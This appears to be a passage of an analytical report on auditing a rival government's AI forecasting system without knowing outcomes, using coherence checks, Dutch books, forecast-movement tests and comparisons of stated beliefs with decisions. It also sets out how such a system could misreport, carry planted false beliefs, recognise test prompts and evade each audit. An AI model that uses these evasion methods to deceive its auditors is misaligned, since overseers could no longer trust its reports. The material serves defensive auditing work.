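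Betting gives a natural measure of the size of a contradiction. Suppose Red's system had to trade tickets that each pay 1 if a claim is true, at prices equal to its own probabilities. Blue buys a ticket on *H* for 0.02 and sells one on "*H* and *E*" for 0.06, which leaves it 0.04 ahead. If both *H* and *E* are true, the two tickets cancel. If only *H* is true, Blue gains another 1, and otherwise neither ticket pays. Blue makes at least 0.04 in every case, and a set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when a Dutch book against it exists. The bets are imaginary, so the test works even though nobody could ever settle a bet on *H*.

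Red can repair the contradiction by changing any one of the three answers.

| Repair | New value | What it costs Red |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the probability of *H* | 0.06 | Some of the reassurance Red wanted to give |
| Lower the probability of *E* | 0.067 | A Brier score on *E* that is 0.018 worse on average |
| Lower the probability of *H* if *E* happens | 0.10 | Nothing, because nobody can score it |

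The calculated loss in score from the second repair assumes that 0.20 was right. If Red used that repair often, Blue could detect it with the direct test in about 71 events of this kind. The third repair moves the bias from one unscored answer to another and keeps the scored forecast honest. The direct test therefore cannot detect it, so a government that cares about its score will choose it.

This works however many scorable questions are added. Suppose the system forecasts every scorable event honestly. For each combination of outcomes, Red's government picks any probability of *H* it likes, then sets *P*(*H*) to the average of those choices, weighted by how likely each combination is. The answers form a valid probability distribution, so they pass every coherence test. If the government picks 0.02 every time, *P*(*H*) is 0.02.

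Coherence tests are therefore useful mainly against a government that plants one false answer without working out what else has to change. Blue can make that mistake more likely by asking about *H* in different wordings, under different conditions and in combination with other events. A belief that spreads through the model, as most of the planted beliefs in the earlier experiments did, would probably produce fewer contradictions than an instruction to report one false number.

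### How coherent language models are

Language models contradict themselves often enough for these tests to be worth running. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) applied ten logical checks to models from 2024. One tested whether the probabilities a model gave for an event happening and not happening added up to 1. Another tested whether the probability of two events both happening equalled the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, the rule that Red's system broke. A model failed a check if its error was at least as bad as giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the first of these checks 58% of the time and the second 41%.

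More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though this depended on the check. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations on the same two sets were 0.60 and −0.36. The link exists partly because better models do better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions of one type, the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate or pass other types of check more often. A model can also pass several of the checks by answering 0.5 to everything. Their collection includes 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which they could run years before the answers were known.

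Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for contradictions across a whole set of answers by calculating the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from them. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of unnamed stocks and asked, in a separate session for each question, for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to a small loss, 0.3833 to a small gain and 0.8167 to "either of these", which should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. By betting a third of a unit on each answer, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

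The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and accuracy were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. The method also worked on forecasts of daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. At those horizons, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times as large as for next-day returns.

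The number of contradictions depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions about a stock together, its contradictions almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks increased them, in some cases tenfold, and even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. Blue should put each question to a fresh copy of Red's system that can't see the others, because a system that sees the whole list can make its answers fit together. Blue should also vary the irrelevant details.

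Checking a long list of answers for contradictions is difficult. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines whether a predictor's answers to many conditional questions can be checked for consistency in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. The obvious method considers every combination of outcomes, but 30 yes-or-no events have over a billion combinations. Checking small groups of answers is quicker but can miss contradictions. If a system gives each of three rivals for one job a probability of 0.5, any two of its answers are consistent, but all three add up to 1.5.

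### Proving error without outcomes

Contradictions between a system's forecasts can prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose that over many events a system gives an average probability of 0.8 to "it will happen" and 0.8 to "it will not happen". The true frequencies must add up to 1 whatever the outcomes are, but the average forecasts add up to 1.6, so the two sets of forecasts must be off by an average of at least 0.3. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) extends this reasoning to larger sets of related questions, producing a certificate that the system's calibration error is at least a certain size without using any outcomes.

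Kato tested four AI text classifiers on two collections of texts. One of the eight combinations didn't qualify for the main study after a pilot. The other seven all had certificates above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and each took between 170 and 1,580 texts to rise above zero. The lowest belonged to Jev, a commercial model whose documentation describes it as calibrated. An auditor can ask thousands of such questions quickly, since nobody has to wait for answers. But the certificates cover only unconditional questions, so Blue would have to ask for the probability of "*H* and *E*" instead of *H* given *E*.

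A certificate doesn't identify the wrong answer. Kato proves that, without further assumptions, for any chosen question, some possible outcomes would make it look perfectly calibrated and put all the error on the others. In an audit, scoring can narrow the search. If Red's forecasts of events like *E* turn out accurate, the contradiction in the earlier example has to come from *P*(*H*) or *P*(*H* | *E*). Blue still can't tell whether Red understated the general risk of a strike or overstated the effect of a war.

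A similar calculation applies to disagreements between the two systems. If Red's system gives an average probability of 0.9 to retaliation over many hypothetical attacks, and Blue's gives 0.3, at least one of them is wrong by 0.3 or more on average. Blue can know this without any attack taking place, but it can't know which system is wrong.

Certificates may seem to contradict a theorem by Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, which shows that a system's outputs alone reveal nothing about its calibration error. Suppose a system gives 0.6 to every event on a list. If 60% of the events happen, its error is zero, and if none happen, its error is 0.6. The outputs are identical in both cases, so a test that uses only the outputs has to return the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them. A second AI system acting as judge faces the same limit, however capable it is,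 if it has no access to outcomes. (Wang puts the worst-case error at one half or more, which requires a system that gives zero to events that always happen. The same argument gives at least a quarter for any system, because its average forecast must differ by at least a half from what happens if all the events occur or if none do.)

The two results are compatible because Wang considers the error in only one set of forecasts, which is consistent with any pattern of outcomes. Suppose the same system gives 0.6 to each event happening and also 0.6 to it not happening. These forecasts add up to 1.2, so no pattern of outcomes can make both sets right, and the average error over both is at least 0.1. But either set could still be perfect on its own, depending on the outcomes, so the error in either one alone is still unknown. Kato likewise proves that outputs can never refute the answers to a single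 question, unless its answer is certain by logic.

A system can have a certificate of zero without being calibrated. If it gives 0.6 to every event and 0.4 to its opposite, it is perfectly coherent even if none of the events ever happens. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. An honest system that had learned about nuclear crises mainly from novels could also be coherent but wrong.

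Red can also remove contradictions before it reports, for example with a program that replaces the system's answers with the nearest coherent set. If every question is scored, this improves the total Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a system gives 0.8 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite. Changing these to 0.65 and 0.35 lowers the total penalty from 0.29 to 0.245 if the event happens, and from 0.89 to 0.845 if it doesn't. Every certificate is then zero, but Kato shows that the system's calibration error can be larger than before. Blue would have to find the program when it inspects the frozen system.

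### How an unsettled forecast should move

Blue can also ask Red's system about retaliation repeatedly as news arrives. A forecaster that uses information well can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall. If it expects to say 0.5 next month, it should say 0.5 now. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this principle to derive a test that doesn't require knowing the outcome.

Let *p*ₜ be the forecast at time *t*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)². Uncertainty at any time is *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a forecaster whose probabilities are right,

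expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof for one step uses only the fact that the average of the next forecast, *p*₁, equals the current one, *p*₀. Writing E for an average over the possible news,

expected movement = E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀²

expected reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] = E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀².

Adding up the steps extends the result to a series of any length, even one that stops before the question is settled. A forecaster may therefore change its mind a lot only if it tends to end up more certain.

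Suppose Red's system gives these five monthly forecasts of retaliation:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Squared change | – | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.210 |

The movement adds up to 0.255, but the system is exactly as uncertain at the end as at the start. Its answers swung back and forth, but it learned nothing that lasted. This could happen if the system overreacts to each headline, or if Red's government makes it sound threatening during disputes and calm during negotiations.

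One short series isn't proof, because the identity holds only on average. A little algebra shows that movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals the sum of

(1 − 2*p*ₜ)(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ).

For an honest and accurate forecaster, each term averages zero given what it knew at the time. Chance therefore typically shifts the sum by roughly the square root of the sum of the squared terms, which is 0.17 here. An excess of 0.255 is about 1.5 times that, short of the 1.96 that the earlier tests required. Four independent series like this one would give an excess of 1.02 with a typical variation of 0.34, which would be hard to dismiss as luck. Blue could get more series by asking about different hypothetical attacks, but the same news would affect many of them, so they would count for less than independent ones.

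The formula also shows what the test misses. A term is positive when a forecast moves towards 0.5, even if it ends up on the other side, and negative when it moves further away. A forecast that climbs from 0.30 to 0.70 in steps of 0.10 has terms of both kinds, which partly cancel, so its excess is only 0.04 even though anyone could have predicted each step. A system that answers 0.9 every month passes because it has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. A system that adds 0.2 to every honest forecast also passes, as long as no forecast goes above 1, because its changes are the same as those in the honest forecasts and still average zero. The test therefore cannot expose a lie that stays constant, though it can expose one that varies with the political situation.

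Paleka and colleagues included a related check that doesn't require waiting. The forecaster gives the probability of a claim, the probability of some piece of news, and the probability of the claim with and without that news. The first should equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the news is to occur or not. With the betting measure of contradictions, the check's correlation with Brier scores was only 0.20 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.11 on questions from news articles, so passing it is little evidence of accuracy. Blue could still use the answers to record how Red's system should respond to the news, and later compare that with how it does respond.

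### Scoring the systems against each other

Another way to score a question whose outcome can't be observed is to compare the forecast with somebody else's. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues recommend for long-run risks, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get their scores immediately, and earlier work found that such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the outcome. But the method requires each team to believe that the other is only trying to find the truth, and it fails if they collude. Rivals don't meet these conditions. Red's government decides what its system reports, so it could fix the answer on retaliation at 0.9, and Blue's system would then get its best score by predicting 0.9, whatever it believed. If the two systems shared a mistaken belief about escalation,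 each could also get an excellent score by correctly predicting the other's wrong answer.

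## Testing whether the forecasts are the beliefs the system acts on

A system can pass every test so far and still act on beliefs that differ from its forecasts. Its government could build one component that answers forecasting questions and another that plans, and nothing would force the two to agree. A single neural network could also develop this mismatch by accident, because stating a probability and choosing an action are separate tasks. To predict when a rival's system would arm, the auditor has to compare the system's forecasts with its decisions.

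### What decisions add to forecasts

Suppose Red's system gives a 0.3 probability of a breach at each of 100 sites. It decides in separate sessions whether to arm at each one.

| Decision | Sites | Breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Don't arm | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All sites | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The forecasts of 0.3 are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 sites had breaches. An auditor who saw only the forecasts would conclude that the system can't tell one site from another. But if it couldn't, breaches would be about as common where it armed as where it didn't, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 80,000 tries. The system acted as if it put the probability near 0.5 at half the sites and near 0.1 at the rest.

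Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a general test called conditional independence. Among cases with the same stated probability, the action should carry no further information about the outcome. The test doesn't require the auditor to know the system's objective or assume that it always picks the best action. It assumes only that the system chooses its probabilities of acting, *q*, to maximize

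the sum over actions of *q*ₐ*U*ₐ(*p*), minus *C*(*q*).

Here *p* is the system's belief, *U*ₐ(*p*) is the expected value of action *a* given that belief, and *C* is a strictly convex penalty, which allows for some randomness in the choice. The evidence enters this formula only through *p*. Once *p* is fixed, any remaining variation in the choice is random and can't be related to the outcome. The argument holds even if the belief is badly wrong.

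The argument assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Suppose the 50 sites where Red's system armed are near the capital, where a breach would do more damage. The system might believe that the chance of a breach is 0.3 at every site, arm where the stakes are higher, and not know that breaches are more common there. It would then fail the test without hiding anything. The auditor should therefore compare only cases with similar stakes.

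Rounding can also cause a failure. A system that believes 0.26 at some sites and 0.34 at others may report 0.3 for all of them but act on the unrounded numbers. The gap would then be only about eight percentage points. At 5% significance and 80% power, as before, the auditor would need about 1,030 cases with the same forecast to detect it, compared with 41 for the 40-point gap in the table. The size of a failure therefore matters more than whether there is one.

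### Whether actions follow the forecasts

A system that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the independence test, because its actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which requires that as the stated probability of an event rises, the system shifts towards actions that are more useful if the event happens. When the system has only two actions, the share of cases in which it arms should never fall as the stated probability of cheating rises.

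If the system has more than two actions to choose from, let *d*ₐ be how much more action *a* is worth if the event happens than if it doesn't. The average of *d*ₐ, weighted by how often the system picks each action, should not fall as the forecast rises. If the auditor doesn't know the values of *d*ₐ, the auditor can search by computer for values that make the average rise with the forecast. If no such values exist, the system fails the test.

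The auditor can run this test even on questions that can't be scored, because it doesn't require outcomes. Blue could describe 200 imaginary treaties, ask Red's system how likely secret cheating would be under each, and ask in separate sessions whether to arm. Suppose the results are as follows, with 50 treaties in each column.

| Stated chance of cheating | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
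| Share of treaties under which it arms | 20% | 60% | 40% | 90% |

The drop from 60% to 40% is about two standard errors, so it is probably not luck. The test doesn't require knowing whether anyone would have cheated.

But many lies preserve the order of the forecasts. If a system halves every probability before reporting it, it still passes the test, because its highest reports still go with its highest beliefs. A system that always reports 0.9 also passes, because the auditor has no lower forecasts to compare.

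Repeating the decisions may catch a system that always reports 0.9. The formula above implies that the system should have the same chance of taking each action in two cases with the same belief and the same stakes. If it reports 0.9 for two treaties with the same stakes, but arms in 19 of 20 fresh sessions about one and 1 of 20 about the other, something besides the stated belief is driving its choice. This could be an unreported belief about cheating, or just the wording of the scenario.

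### What a declared objective adds

If Red also declares its system's objective, Blue can calculate when the system should act. Under the payoffs in the earlier arming example, the system should arm when the probability of cheating is above 0.2. If it states 0.1 and arms anyway, either the stated probability or the declared objective is wrong, but Blue can't tell which from the decision.

Blue can learn more by varying the stakes. If arming costs 20 and being caught unarmed costs *L*, the system should arm when it believes the probability of attack is above 20/*L*. Setting *L* to 200, 100, 50, 40 and 25 gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. A system that believes the probability is 0.3 should arm only at the first two, which places its belief between 0.2 and 0.4 whatever it reported. Blue also doesn't need to know the outcomes for this test, but it works only if the system adopts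 the payoffs it is given. If the system privately doubles *L*, it will also arm at 0.4 and 0.5, and Blue will wrongly conclude that its belief is between 0.5 and 0.8.

A system's declared objective could be wrong even if nobody is lying, because language models aren't reliable at describing the objectives they act on. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions in medical cases, then inferred what relative weights on missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals best explained the decisions. All the models struggled to describe the weights that explained their own choices, and to adopt different weights when a prompt specified them.

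Estimating the system's objective from its decisions has the same problem, because the estimate depends on the stated beliefs. If Red's system arms when its true belief exceeds 0.2 but reports half of what it believes, it will seem to arm above 0.1. Blue would then infer that the system treats being caught unarmed as twice as bad as it actually does.

When outcomes are available, an auditor who trusts the objective can measure how much the mismatch matters. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the avoidable loss from a decision into two parts:

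avoidable loss = loss from the stated belief + loss from departing from it.

The avoidable loss has two parts. The first is how much more the system would lose by acting on its stated beliefs than by acting on the true probabilities. The second is how much more it actually lost than it would have by acting on its stated beliefs. In the 100-site example, a system that acted on its forecasts of 0.3 would arm every site, at a cost of 2,000. Red's system armed 50 sites for 1,000 and lost 500 from five breaches at the others, for a total of 1,500. If the true probabilities were 0.5 at the armed sites and 0.1 at the others, no policy could have done better on average. The first part is then 500 and the second is −500, so the avoidable loss is zero. A negative second part like this suggests that the system acted on better information than it reported.

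### How closely models act on what they report

In their first paper, Yamin and colleagues tested three models from 2025, running GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models estimated the probability of heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant colic from patient descriptions. In separate sessions, they chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. There were 200 cases for each condition.

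All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the independence test. To see how much the decisions added, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the average squared error. In the 100-site example, the reduction would be 19%.

| Model | Average fall in error | 95% interval |
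|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The size of the fall depended as much on the subject as on the model, averaging 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, they clearly shifted towards the appropriate actions as their stated probabilities rose. Six results were inconclusive, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated monotonicity.

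In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single belief could explain a model's different answers about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and finding the hidden enemy in transcripts of the party game Werewolf. They used 16 prompts per case, asking how likely something was in three and asking for a decision in the other 13. They then inferred the model's belief about each case as a single number and checked whether a belief inferred from some answers could predict the others.

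The answers of highly capable models were usually predictable. When a model answered differently in two cases, the predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Four of the decision thresholds in this experiment came in three equivalent forms. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%, another penalized a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not. Of the three models they show as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three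 forms, and often took bets only at a higher probability.

In the most capable models, decisions also carried little information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief. But this test is easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues', because the inferred belief came from all 16 answers, including the decisions.

Werewolf involves deception, so it is closer to an arms race than kidney screening is, but the models only judged transcripts of other players' games. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small models play five games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. The models' actions were the best response to their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. Even this result is ambiguous, because the prompt for beliefs assumed an opponent who couldn't be exploited and the prompt for actions described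 no opponent, so the models may have assumed different opponents. Blue should describe the situation identically when it asks for a forecast and for a decision.

### What pulls forecasts and actions apart

A system's actions usually match its forecasts more closely when it reasons before acting. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability of an event and the loss from each mistake, and asked only for the best action. It chose correctly 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, and reliably with moderate reasoning.

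Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The gap is the expected value the model lost by not making the best move for its estimated belief. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The first figure is unreliable because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The clearest evidence of a gap is three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

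Reasoning also makes a single forecast less informative about what the system will do in another session. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for that case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Blue should therefore average over many sessions before it accuses Red's system of acting on a different belief.

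A persuasive display can change actions while barely affecting forecasts. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether share prices would rise over ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give the client a forecast, search for more information or decline. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when shown only the question and 54.0% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet their average stated probability was 4.7 percentage points from 50% without the panel and only 7.7 points from 50% with it. In a related experiment with cryptocurrency prices, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one.

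This isn't strictly a contradiction between belief and action, because Aggarwal set no payoffs and a model that answers "52%" hasn't acted as if it were certain. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a forecast at least 15 points from 50%. Still, a system that advises caution when Blue asks a bare question might act more readily when a military dashboard presents the same situation.

More capable models weren't consistently better here. On questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a forecast 86% of the time when it saw a full panel, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Capability seems to help a system apply a stated rule to a stated belief, but it may not help the system decide for itself whether it knows enough to act.

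A developer can also train forecasts and decisions separately. Sun and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on artificial data, hail warnings and clinical notes. Training only the stated probabilities made them more accurate but improved decisions much less when the model decided in a separate session. Training only the decisions improved them but barely changed the stated probabilities. Red could therefore improve its system's forecasts for the audit while leaving its decisions largely unchanged. Training on both kinds of task improved both.

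### Finding decisions to compare

An auditor sees very few real strategic decisions. A state may decide only once in a decade whether to arm against a particular rival, and even the 40-point gap in the first example takes 41 cases to detect. Red's officials may also overrule their system, so Blue can't assume that Red's conduct matches the system's advice.

Auditors can simulate many decisions, but the system can easily recognise an imaginary treaty in a prompt as a test. Santos-Grueiro's bound therefore puts little limit on how much the system's behaviour in real use might differ from its behaviour in the test.

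The models in these experiments also had no reason to mislead anyone. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated system. Red could add a program that takes the false forecast, compares it with the threshold from the declared objective, and returns the matching action. In simulations, the system would then pass the independence, monotonicity and threshold tests, and the false actions would do Red no harm.

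The same trick would be expensive in real use. If Red's system had acted on its stated 0.3 at all 100 sites, Red would have paid 2,000 instead of 1,500. Decisions with real consequences are therefore much better evidence than simulated ones. Red could seal its system's advice on routine matters, such as when to evacuate citizens from a neutral country or buy grain before a bad harvest, and open it once the outcomes are known. The sides would have to list these decisions beforehand. Otherwise, Red could open only the advice that matched its forecasts.

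A system with a permanently planted false belief could pass even this test honestly, because it would act on that belief. Blue would then be right about how the system will behave, even though the belief is wrong. If Red switches the belief on only for the audit, simulations run with the same instructions will show forecasts that match the system's actions. To detect the switch, Blue would need to see decisions the system made with the belief off, and Red is least likely to share those decisions when they concern war with Blue.
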